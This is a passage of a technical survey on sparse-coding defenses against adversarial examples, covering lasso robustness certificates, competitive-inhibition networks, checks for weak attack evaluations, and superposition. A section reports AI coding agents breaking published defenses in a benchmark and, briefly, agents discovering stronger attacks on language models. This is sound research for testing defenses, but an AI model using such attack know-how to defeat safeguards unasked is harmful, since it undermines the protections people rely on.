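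The benchmark suggests that an outside test would now be cheap. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced a k-WTA network's accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0% within ε = 8/255, at an average cost of about 50 cents per defense. The same agent broke only six of the 51 real-world implementations, and most of its failures came from being unable to run research code or find a usable gradient. A usable gradient would be hard to find for the front end, since its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers have already published one workaround, the copy with a decoder that reproduces the picture, along with the code for the 2020 defense and its attacks.

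## Sparse inference that accounts for overlap between atoms

Unlike the dictionary front end, sparse inference corrects for overlap between atoms by searching for a few that together rebuild the input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proved that small enough perturbations can't change the answer of a classifier built this way, but for the paper's models of handwritten digits, the guarantee can't extend beyond an ℓ2 distance of 0.15. Larger networks that use sparse inference as their first layer have no such guarantee, and white-box attacks defeated them.

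### Projecting and solving

The length-1 atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. If the input is d₁ itself, its projections onto the two atoms are 1 and 0.6. A front end that keeps every projection above 0.5 selects both atoms, although only d₁ is present.

The alternative is to solve for the code z that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

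a problem known as the lasso. With λ = 0.1, the solution for the input d₁ is (0.9, 0). Once the first atom accounts for 0.9 of the input, the remainder is (0.1, 0). Its projection onto the second atom is 0.06, too small to justify the penalty of 0.1 per unit of coefficient. This effect is called explaining away. It also works when both atoms are present:

| Input | Projections | Lasso code |
|---|---|---|
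| d₁ | 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.90 and 0 |
| d₁ + 0.5 d₂ | 1.30 and 1.10 | 0.94 and 0.44 |

Apart from a small shrinkage caused by the penalty, the lasso recovers the true strengths.

That removes false readings caused by features that are really in the picture, but an attacker can still add a feature. In the earlier hundred-neuron example, the attack raised the target's reading from 0.1 to 0.6. With the lasso at λ = 0.1, the reading rises from 0 to 0.41. The lasso removes the interference but leaves most of the attack, because a push of 0.05 on every neuron is exactly half a copy of the target's direction. The lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so it favors describing the push with one target coefficient of 0.5 over using a hundred single-neuron coefficients that add up to 5.

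Solving the lasso can also magnify a perturbation. When both atoms in the first example are active, with their overlap of 0.6, a perturbation of length 1 along d₁ − d₂ changes the lasso code by 1/√(1 − 0.6), or 1.58, but changes the projections by only 0.63. Subtracting one atom from the other cancels what they share, so reproducing the perturbation takes larger coefficients, with opposite signs. At an overlap of 0.95, the code would change by 4.5.

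*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Luther and Seung, 2022) traces the instability of sparse codes to such cancellation among active atoms. A nearest-neighbor classifier did worse on their sparse codes than on the original images. With enough labeled examples, a linear classifier did better on the codes than on the images, but no better than on the output of a random feedforward network. Luther and Seung studied distortions rather than attacks, but an attacker who knows the dictionary can look for the same directions.

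### The encoder gap

Any guarantee about the code depends on how close the unused atoms are to entering it. Let r = x − Dz be the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. At the lasso solution, every atom in use satisfies |dᵢ·r| = λ, and every other atom satisfies |dᵢ·r| ≤ λ. An unused atom's slack, λ − |dᵢ·r|, is the amount by which it falls short of entering the code.

Sulam and colleagues define the encoder gap τₛ as the (s + 1)th smallest slack. If the code uses exactly s atoms, their slacks are zero and τₛ is the slack of the unused atom closest to entering the code. Choosing a larger s gives up the guarantee for a few borderline atoms but widens the gap for the rest.

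A perturbation of length ν can change an unused atom's projection onto the remainder by at most ν directly, and by at most another ν as the code readjusts. So if ν is less than τₛ/2, the atoms outside the chosen s stay out of the code. In the two-atom example with input d₁ and λ = 0.1, the slacks are 0 and 0.04, so perturbations shorter than 0.02 can't bring in the second atom. An exact calculation shows that bringing it in takes a perturbation of length 0.05, so the guarantee is valid but loose.

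The gap shrinks as atoms overlap more. For an input that consists of a single atom, it is λ(1 − μ), where μ is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms. The gap is 0.4λ when μ is 0.6 and 0.05λ when μ is 0.95. A larger λ widens the gap but also removes more of the signal. In the example, raising λ to 0.3 triples the gap to 0.12 and lowers the first coefficient from 0.9 to 0.7.

Sulam and colleagues also give a condition for inputs made from k atoms plus noise of length up to ν. If

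$$k < \tfrac13\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big),$$

then, for a suitable λ, the gap exceeds λ − 7.5μν for every s above k. Their synthetic dictionary has 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, close to the lowest possible value of 0.041, and the condition allows six atoms per input. The dictionary front end's coherence is at least 0.137, which would allow two at most.

Conditions of this kind are pessimistic. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps for synthetic inputs made from 15 atoms and for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with learned dictionaries. The gap is more useful than coherence in that one can measure it on real images without assuming that a few atoms generated them.

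### What the certificate guarantees

The coefficients can change even when the set of candidate atoms is stable. If ν < τₛ/2, the whole code moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ), where ηₛ measures how far the dictionary distorts the lengths of combinations of s atoms. For the two atoms above, η₂ = 0.6, which gives the same factor of 1.58 as before.

Let ρ be the margin, the difference between the highest class score and the next highest, and let c be the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The linear classifier's answer can't change as long as

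$$\nu \le \min\Big\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\Big\}.$$

The first limit prevents new atoms from entering the code, and the second keeps the change in the code too small to overcome the margin. ηₛ is generally intractable to compute exactly, but it is never more than (s − 1)μ. This bound gives a usable certificate for up to 19 atoms at a coherence of 0.054, and up to eight at 0.137.

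The certificate doesn't depend on any attack, so masked gradients can't inflate it as they inflated the robust accuracies reported for k-WTA.

On synthetic data with two separable classes and margins of at least 0.05, PGD changed no labels within the certified radius, and Sulam and colleagues describe the bound as somewhat loose. They also trained MNIST classifiers with 256 atoms and computed certificates for 200 test digits. The share of digits that were both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it takes a lot of computation and its guarantee has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.01%. The lasso certificate is deterministic and quick to compute.

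The certified radii are small. No slack can exceed λ, so the radius can't exceed λ/2, which is 0.10 for the MNIST model with λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for the one with λ = 0.3. The analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, but a typical digit has length 9.4 on the usual scale. If the digits were scaled to length 1, a radius of 0.15 would correspond to about 1.4 on the usual scale. A radius of that size would guarantee protection against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, a quarter of the limit in the main tests of the wavelet front end.

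The MNIST model is also an easy case because its atoms need not overlap. It has 256 atoms for images of 784 pixels, so the atoms could all be perpendicular, and the training loss penalized any overlap between them. The certificate worked on these real images, but it has not yet been shown to give useful radii for a dictionary with many times more atoms than dimensions.

Sulam and colleagues also bounded the difference between robust error on training data and on new data. The main term grows roughly as √((d + 1)p/m) for p atoms, d input dimensions and m training examples. With 60,000 MNIST digits and 256 atoms, this is about 1.8 even without its logarithmic factors. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound isn't useful for a model of that size.

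### From one layer to several

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, extended the idea to ordinary ReLU networks, which also have many inactive units on any given input. If a unit with weights w and bias b is off at input t, the input must move by at least

$$\frac{|w\cdot t+b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

to switch it on. Consider three inactive units at distances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01. A certificate that requires all three to stay off has a radius of at most 0.01. If it treats the third unit as though it were active, the limit rises to 0.4. The cost is a looser bound on how fast the output can change, because more units now count towards it.

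The method searches for the choice that gives the largest certified radius, and its general theorem includes the 2020 certificate as a special case. Muthukumar and Sulam report that, for typical trained networks, it improves two- to threefold on the global Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify any perturbation. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST and SVHN and left convolutional networks for later work. Their bound on robust error becomes vacuous when a network has many more weights than training examples, as most modern image networks do.

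Depth weakens these certificates because each layer can enlarge the perturbation that reaches the next. If each of the first four layers can double it, the fifth layer's tolerance is one-sixteenth as large when measured at the input. Convolutional dictionaries add another difficulty because they contain the same pattern at every position, and a smooth pattern overlaps heavily with a copy of itself moved by one pixel. Sulam and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence conditions may become prohibitive for such dictionaries.

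Other theoretical work has tried to extend the analysis beyond a single layer. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that feedforward networks may amplify input errors, while iterative sparse inference can be provably insensitive to them if coherence is low. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (2022) extends stability theorems for sparse codes to groups of atoms, multiple layers and skip connections. Because solving for sparse codes is slow, it proposes using a feedforward network to estimate which groups are active. A guarantee for the exact code doesn't automatically cover this estimate, and an attacker may be able to fool the network separately.

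### Units that inhibit each other

A network can solve the lasso through competition between its units. In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), each atom has a unit with an internal state uₖ and an output aₖ. The network repeats the update

$$u_k \leftarrow u_k + h\Big(d_k\cdot x - u_k - \sum_{n\neq k}(d_k\cdot d_n)\,a_n\Big), \qquad a_k = \max(u_k-\lambda,\,0),$$

where h is a step size. The input drives each unit by its projection, and every active unit inhibits the others in proportion to their overlap. This version allows only positive coefficients. For the input d₁, with λ = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the outputs develop as follows:

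| Update | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| At rest | 0.90 | 0 |

Both units respond at first. As the first grows stronger, it suppresses the second, and the network settles on the lasso code.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, argue that this competition makes adversarial examples more meaningful. A ReLU unit's response depends only on the input's projection onto its weights, so moving the input at right angles to the weights has no effect. The same movement usually lowers an LCA unit's response, because it excites competing units. For example, moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) leaves its projection onto the first atom at 1 but lowers the first LCA unit's output from 0.90 to 0.56. Paiton and colleagues conclude that to strengthen a unit's response,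 an attacker must move the picture towards that unit's preferred pattern. A successful attack should then look more like the wrong class.

The same example suggests a drawback, since an attacker can weaken the first unit by exciting its competitor, which wouldn't work on a ReLU unit.

Paiton and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and on grayscale, cropped CIFAR-10 images. They compared networks with an LCA first layer to ordinary networks that had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and matched confidence. The attack picked a wrong class at random and followed the gradient until the network gave that class 90% confidence, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Across 10,000 test images, the two-layer LCA networks needed a larger average squared perturbation in all but one comparison. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. The perturbed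 MNIST digits often resembled the target class, but there was no clear resemblance in the CIFAR-10 images.

These results don't give robust accuracy at any fixed limit on perturbation size. An attack that stops at 90% confidence has usually gone past the point where the label changes, and an attack with poor gradients may follow a longer path than necessary, which would make the network look more robust than it is. Paiton and colleagues state that they didn't study how the competition affects the distance to the boundary between classes.

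### Attacks through the sparse layer

An attacker has a straightforward way to get gradients through LCA, which is to treat each update of the loop as another layer of the network and backpropagate through all of them. The exact lasso code changes continuously with the input as long as the solution is unique, without the jumps that k-WTA produces.

Many early tests didn't attack the sparse layer. Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) reported in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* that sparse coding classifiers resisted adversarial examples transferred from other deep networks. That is little evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker who targets the sparse classifier directly. In his slides for *LCANets*, Teti lists several defenses that encoded and rebuilt the image before classifying it, and notes that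 the attacks used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. He includes Paiton and colleagues, but they define their attack by the gradient of the full classifier's loss with respect to the image, a gradient that would pass through the LCA layer.

In *LCANets* (2022), Michael Teti and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory put an LCA layer in front of standard convolutional networks and ran what they describe as the first attacks with full knowledge of such a layer. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and two human-action video datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The networks matched ordinary ones on clean inputs and did much better on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. They were also competitive on UCF-101 under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. But they were not robust to PGD with full access, and *LCANets* concludes that sparse coding layers are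 "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

An LCA layer did improve adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 in the same work. This result would need testing with attacks other than the PGD used in such training, because k-WTA also appeared to strengthen adversarial training until a better attack removed the gain.

In *LCANets++*, a follow-up on speech, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) measured a similar failure. They trained small networks to distinguish the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop", and attacked the numerical features computed from each recording. They compared an ordinary network of two convolutional layers with versions in which one or both layers used LCA. In the "trained substitute" rows, the attacker queries the target, trains a copy and transfers adversarial examples from it to the target.

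| Attack | Limit | Ordinary network | One LCA layer | Two LCA layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 86.4% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Trained substitute | 0.01 | 86.5% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.01 | 43.9% | 26.1% | 67.9% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% |
| Random noise | 0.03 | 86.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Trained substitute | 0.03 | 86.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
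| Fast gradient sign method | 0.03 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% |

With perturbations limited to 0.01, random noise barely affected the network with one LCA layer, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 2.8%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary network. Cancellation between active atoms might explain why the LCA network was easier to attack, though Dibbo and colleagues didn't test that.

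Dibbo and colleagues present the network with two LCA layers as the robust design, but their figures give reason to doubt this. Raising the PGD limit from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, whereas accuracy should keep falling as larger perturbations are allowed. At 0.03, a single gradient step left 41.4% accuracy, while PGD, which should be at least as effective, left 56.7%. Guessing among the three words would score about a third, so PGD had room to lower accuracy further. Both patterns suggest that PGD was using misleading gradients through the two inference loops, and Dibbo and colleagues don't say how they computed those gradients.

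The substitute attack is a poor test of the two-layer design, because it did no more damage than random noise to any of the three networks, including the undefended one. A better test would be an attack that compares the network's outputs over larger changes to the input, like the attacks that broke k-WTA.

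## Why the original evaluations missed the attacks

When an attack fails to fool a defended network, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit or the attack failed to find one. Most of the original tests of sparse defenses could not tell which was the case. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares evaluating a defense to proving a theorem, because the designer has to show that no attacker can succeed. The paper argues that critics should be able to reject an evaluation without first breaking the defense, just as a mathematician can reject a proof by finding a faulty step without disproving the theorem.

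The designers' own results sometimes showed signs of a weak attack. Transfer attacks had succeeded more often than white-box attacks against stochastic activation pruning and one k-WTA network, but neither group of designers followed this up in its original paper.

### Checks on an attack

One of the easiest checks is to rerun the attack with larger and larger perturbation limits. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can score above 10% on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. A higher score at that limit means the attack is failing. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the limit grows, but the speech network with two sparse-inference layers lost only 2.1 points when the limit tripled.

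A plot of the loss can show why an attack fails. In a working attack, the loss climbs and then levels off, whereas against k-WTA it swung up and down for 400 steps.

Running an attack with more steps and more random restarts tests whether it ran long enough. If accuracy keeps falling, as it did for the dictionary front end between 10 and 100 restarts, the reported figure is too high. If accuracy stays stable, the figure may still be too high, because an attack can settle in a poor direction. This happened on k-WTA, where an attack using averaged gradients stalled but one using finite differences broke the defense.

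Attacks that use no gradients can reveal that gradient-based attacks failed because of the gradients, as Square Attack did for k-WTA. The choice of attack also matters, since ZOO, which makes only tiny changes, was far less effective against the same defense.

### Planting an adversarial example

These checks reveal a flawed evaluation only if its results look wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test instead gives the attack a problem known to have a solution.

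The tester keeps the defended network except for its last layer, which turns the final features into class scores. For one test picture, the tester makes 999 randomly altered copies inside the allowed region and one copy at a corner of it, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε. The tester then trains a new last layer with only two classes, one for the corner copy and one for the original and the other copies. If the new layer separates the two classes perfectly, the corner copy is an adversarial example for the original picture. If it doesn't, the tester skips that picture.

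The attack from the defense's original evaluation now starts from the clean image and tries to reach the other class. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the passing score at 0.95.

The staircase used earlier, f(x) = 0.1 × ⌊10x⌋, can represent a defended network with a single feature. Suppose the clean input is 0.55, the perturbation limit is 0.3, and the planted example is at 0.85, where the feature is 0.8. Copies between 0.35 and 0.75 have features from 0.3 to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.79 separates them from the planted example. An attacker who follows the derivative fails the test because the derivative is zero at 0.55, which leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who compares f at 0.33 and 0.77 estimates a slope of about 0.91, moves up to 0.85 and passes.

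But in this example, an attacker who guesses at random would also pass. One-twelfth of the allowed range lies above 0.8, so at least one of forty guesses would land there 97% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues run a random attack alongside the real one and don't trust a pass unless the real attack does much better. They also make the test harder by moving the border between the two classes almost up to the planted example, which leaves very few other adversarial examples to find by chance. If the test is too hard, even a good attack fails, so they start with a hard version and ease it until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that success rate fails the test.

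Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed, including k-WTA's. They report that the attack in k-WTA's original evaluation fell short of the pass mark, while the later attack that broke the defense passed.

Two of the failures involved defenses that nobody had yet broken. The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' training method found the planted example only 4% of the time. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code, which let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and cut the defense's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense used a detector to reject adversarial pictures, but the original attack ignored it. An attack that accounted for the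 detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its two-class network always classifies the clean picture correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test any harder.

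An evaluation therefore has to pass the test to be trustworthy, but passing doesn't guarantee that it is. Four of the later attacks failed the test and still broke the defenses they targeted. An attack that misses many adversarial examples can still disprove a claim of robustness, although it can't be used as evidence for one.

The thirteen did not include the dictionary front end or stochastic LWTA. The test should work on the front end, which feeds an ordinary classifier. It would have to be adapted for LWTA, because LWTA's features change with every random draw, so the planted copy might count as adversarial on one pass and not on the next.

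### AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks

AutoAttack removes some common mistakes by running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model. Its two versions of PGD differ in the loss they maximize. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, and the other uses

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z stands for the class scores, y is the true class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose that the right class scores 10 and two wrong classes score 4 and 0. The DLR loss is −6/10, or −0.6. Multiplying all the scores by 20 changes neither the network's answers nor this loss, but it shrinks the cross-entropy gradient from about 0.002 to about 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A designer can mask the cross-entropy gradient this way without moving a single adversarial example.

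The other two attacks are FAB and Square Attack. Which of the four works best varies greatly between defenses. FAB found nothing on the k-WTA DenseNet, but it reduced accuracy to 0.71% on a defense that separates classes in the network's hidden layers. The original PGD attack had left accuracy on that defense at 32.32%, and PGD with automatic step size left it at 8.16%.

The four attacks can still give a wrong result when none of them suits the defense. Three follow gradients, so the result for a discontinuous network like k-WTA depends mainly on Square Attack and its 5,000 queries.

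Randomness also interferes with Square Attack, which keeps a change only if it improves on the best result so far. Suppose the right class leads by 2.0 on average and random draws typically shift each reading by 0.5. After a hundred queries, the lowest reading will be about 0.75. A change that lowers the average lead by 0.1 will give a reading below that only about 1% of the time, so the attack rejects nearly all such improvements. The PGD variants have a similar problem because they adjust the step size by comparing noisy losses. This is one reason to doubt LWTA's 82.6%, and RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding randomized models.

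### Searching for an attack automatically

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that chooses attacks for each defense instead of using attacks fixed in advance. The program combines known components, including eight attack algorithms, several losses, averaging over random draws, and BPDA with different substitutes. It can also attack a copy of the network with a layer removed, but it always tests the resulting images on the original network.

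To limit computation, the program tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It then looks for another attack that works on the images the chosen one failed on, selecting up to three attacks in total.

On 10 of 24 defended models, the program found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the results were similar and the program's attacks usually ran about twice as fast. Three of the models were k-WTA networks:

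| k-WTA network | Limit | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| Same network, 30 seconds per picture instead of 1 | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Another adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |

AutoAttack overstated the second network's robust accuracy by at least 47 points. A single step of the fast gradient sign method left 64.7%, slightly less than the full AutoAttack did, which was a warning sign. With the short time limit, the search did little better than AutoAttack. With 30 seconds, it found an attack based on finite differences, the same kind that had broken k-WTA in 2020. Finding that attack took about 26 hours and running it took 38, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack.

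For the network in the last row, Yao and colleagues left finite differences out of the search to test whether the program could break the defense without the technique already known to work. The program selected Square Attack with different losses and reached 2.31%, close to the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues had achieved by hand.

AutoAttack had left five leading RobustBench models with 57.1% to 62.8% robust accuracy, and the search program changed none of those figures by more than 0.08 points. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for adversarial training with ordinary activations, which is the case it was mostly used for. It was much less reliable when Yao and colleagues added randomness to one of these models by rotating each picture by a random angle before classifying it. The rotation made the model easier to attack, but AutoAttack revealed only part of the drop in robust accuracy.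 The unmodified model had 60.0%. With the rotation, AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses left 49.5%, while the search program left 42.0%.

An automated search of this kind can use only the components it is given, so a failed search doesn't prove robustness. A larger library helps only if the attacks in it are good. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. It recommends testing new defenses with attacks other than the usual ones.

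### AI agents as attackers

Language models can now write attack code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents a defense's code and 1,000 images to alter, and counted the defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered images. The k-WTA network was one of the easier targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack left it with 2.0% accuracy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with 8.1%, o1's with 9.5% and GPT-4o's with 10.0%. When o3-mini advised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack was much weaker and left the network with 58.4% accuracy.

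The 2020 attack was public, so it may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because success rates hardly improved even when they gave agents the published attack papers. They also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't definitively break a defense.

The benchmark takes an agent through four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them for the following numbers of the 51 real-world implementations:

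| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on a picture | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time on 24 defenses that a self-study course had rewritten as clean exercises.

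The agents' failures at the later stages resemble the human ones. One agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient that summed the pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defense had masked gradients and the multi-step attack stalled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. A planted example might help in such cases, because the agent could then see that the attack was at fault and not just that accuracy had stayed high.

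Carlini and colleagues report that by July 2025, Claude Opus 4 was breaking 30% of the real-world defenses and 79% of the exercises, and all their agents together broke 37% and 87%. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents also discovered new algorithms for attacking language models that were more effective than the existing ones.

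## Does sparser activity mean less superposition?

A layer can keep most of its units at zero and still store features in overlapping directions. In small trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition grew as features became rarer, which also makes activity sparser. The failure of k-WTA and other sparse defenses is therefore weak evidence about whether reducing superposition would make networks more robust. Experiments that directly control superposition link it to adversarial examples in toy networks, but there is less evidence from ordinary image classifiers, and it is partly contradictory.

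### Active units, rare features and overlapping directions

k-WTA enforces sparse activity, which means that few of a layer's units are active on a given input. Features are sparse in a different sense when each of them occurs on few inputs. This depends mostly on the data; few pictures contain a dog's snout, for example. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by two conditions: the directions in which the network stores its features overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Neither condition involves the number of active units.

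Suppose a layer has 20 neurons and only one feature is present at a time. The layer could store its features in several ways:

| How the layer stores a feature | Neurons active | Features it can hold | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 5% | 20 | 0 |
| On a pair of neurons, equally | 10% | 190 | 0.5 |
| As a pattern of plus and minus values over all neurons | 100% | 20 | 0 |

Two neurons can be chosen from 20 in 190 ways, so the paired layer holds more than nine features per dimension. Each feature overlaps by 0.5 with the 36 others that share one of its neurons. If the feature on neurons 1 and 3 is present at strength 1, both neurons have the value 0.71, and the feature on neurons 1 and 2 reads 0.5 although it is absent. A k-WTA rule with γ = 0.1 keeps the two active neurons and deletes nothing, so the false reading stays at 0.5.

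k-WTA doesn't make the attack harder either. With or without it, the attacker has to move the activations by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 to make the reading for neurons 1 and 2 exceed the reading for neurons 1 and 3. With one neuron per feature, the same switch would take a distance of 0.71.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Every neuron is always active, yet the patterns can all be perpendicular, so no feature interferes with another. Each neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to multiple features (here, all of them), but this comes from rotating the features away from the neurons, not from superposition.

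Real features can be much rarer than the activity of the neurons that carry them. A neuron active on 10% of inputs can respond to about 105 independent features that each occur on one input in a thousand. Many features can therefore still share a neuron in a k-WTA layer at γ = 0.1.

### Why rarer features overlap more

Sharing a dimension hurts the network's performance only when features that share it occur together. Elhage and colleagues analyse the smallest case, where a network must store two features in one dimension and reconstruct both. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and both matter equally.

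The network can give the whole dimension to one feature and always output the mean for the other. Its expected squared error is then the variance of that other feature, p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store the features in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as the positive parts of h and −h. This is exact when at most one feature is present. When both are present, each reconstruction is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, so the overall expected squared error is p²/3.

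| Chance that a feature is present | Error, one feature stored | Error, both stored in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. The network gains more from superposition as features become rarer, because harmful collisions become rarer still. But an attacker can cause a collision deliberately by adding the second feature.

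Trained networks follow the same pattern. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave networks ten features of unequal importance and a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting shown and examined the one with the lowest loss. Adding up the features in each solution they describe gives:

| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons that carry a single feature | Features stored |
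|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature is represented by a different pair of the five neurons, which uses all ten possible pairs. Activity also gets sparser down the table. When features occur half the time and each has its own neuron, a neuron is active on half of the inputs. When features occur 4% of the time and each neuron belongs to four pairs, a neuron is active on about 15% of the inputs. So the network with the sparsest activity also has the most superposition.

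These networks only had to reproduce their inputs, which Elhage and colleagues regard as a weakness because that task doesn't really need a hidden ReLU. They therefore trained other networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which does need one. Neurons again went from carrying one feature to many as the features became rarer.

They also measured vulnerability in networks of the simpler kind, allowing perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's ℓ2 length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. In the sparsest of these networks, masked gradients had made attacks hard to find by gradient descent. These networks were also the most vulnerable, so an evaluator relying on gradients alone could have mistaken them for the most robust.

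Some ways of making activity sparse do remove superposition. Elhage and colleagues report that adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ on the hidden activations to the training loss removes it in their toy networks, though the loss is higher. In the 20-neuron layer, a feature of strength 1 adds 1 to ‖h‖₁ if it has its own neuron, and 1.41 if it is spread over a pair. The penalty therefore favors dedicated neurons, and the network drops features that aren't important enough to get one. The k-WTA rule has no such effect because it doesn't penalize using two winners instead of one. It limits how many units can be active but lets the network share them among features in any way.

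### What the broken defenses imply

One can still argue against superposition reduction from the broken defenses. If overlapping features cause adversarial examples, and k-WTA networks have less overlap because only a tenth of their units are active, then they should have had fewer adversarial examples. But an adaptive attack found one for almost every picture. So either overlap isn't the cause or the sparse networks had as much of it as ordinary ones.

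The argument would count against the superposition account only if someone had shown that overlap fell, and none of the defense papers appears to have measured superposition in the defended networks. Stochastic activation pruning almost certainly left the overlap between learned features unchanged, because it was applied to networks that were already trained. The weights stayed the same, and so did the directions in which each layer writes and reads its features. The k-WTA networks were trained with their activation function, so their features may be arranged differently, but nobody knows whether this increased or reduced the overlap.

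Some sparse front ends used patterns that overlapped. The Santa Barbara dictionary described patches of 48 numbers with 500 atoms, which can't all be perpendicular to one another. The wavelet front end's patterns are all perpendicular, but its robust accuracy still fell to 61% under its designers' own attacks, so removing overlap from the input representation is not enough to make a classifier robust. This result doesn't fully test the superposition account, because the classifier behind the front end was an ordinary network and could have stored its own features in superposition.

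The classifier based on sparse inference comes closest to testing overlap directly. Less overlap between its atoms strengthens its robustness certificate, but the certified perturbations are very small.

The accuracy figures are also too coarse to answer this question. Ordinary ReLU networks and ordinary k-WTA networks both score 0% at ε = 8/255. If k-WTA had moved the nearest adversarial example for a typical picture from 1/255 to 3/255, the improvement would be threefold, as large as the effect in the toy networks, but accuracy at 8/255 would still be zero. Comparing the smallest successful perturbations would reveal such a change, but only with an attack that works equally well on both networks.

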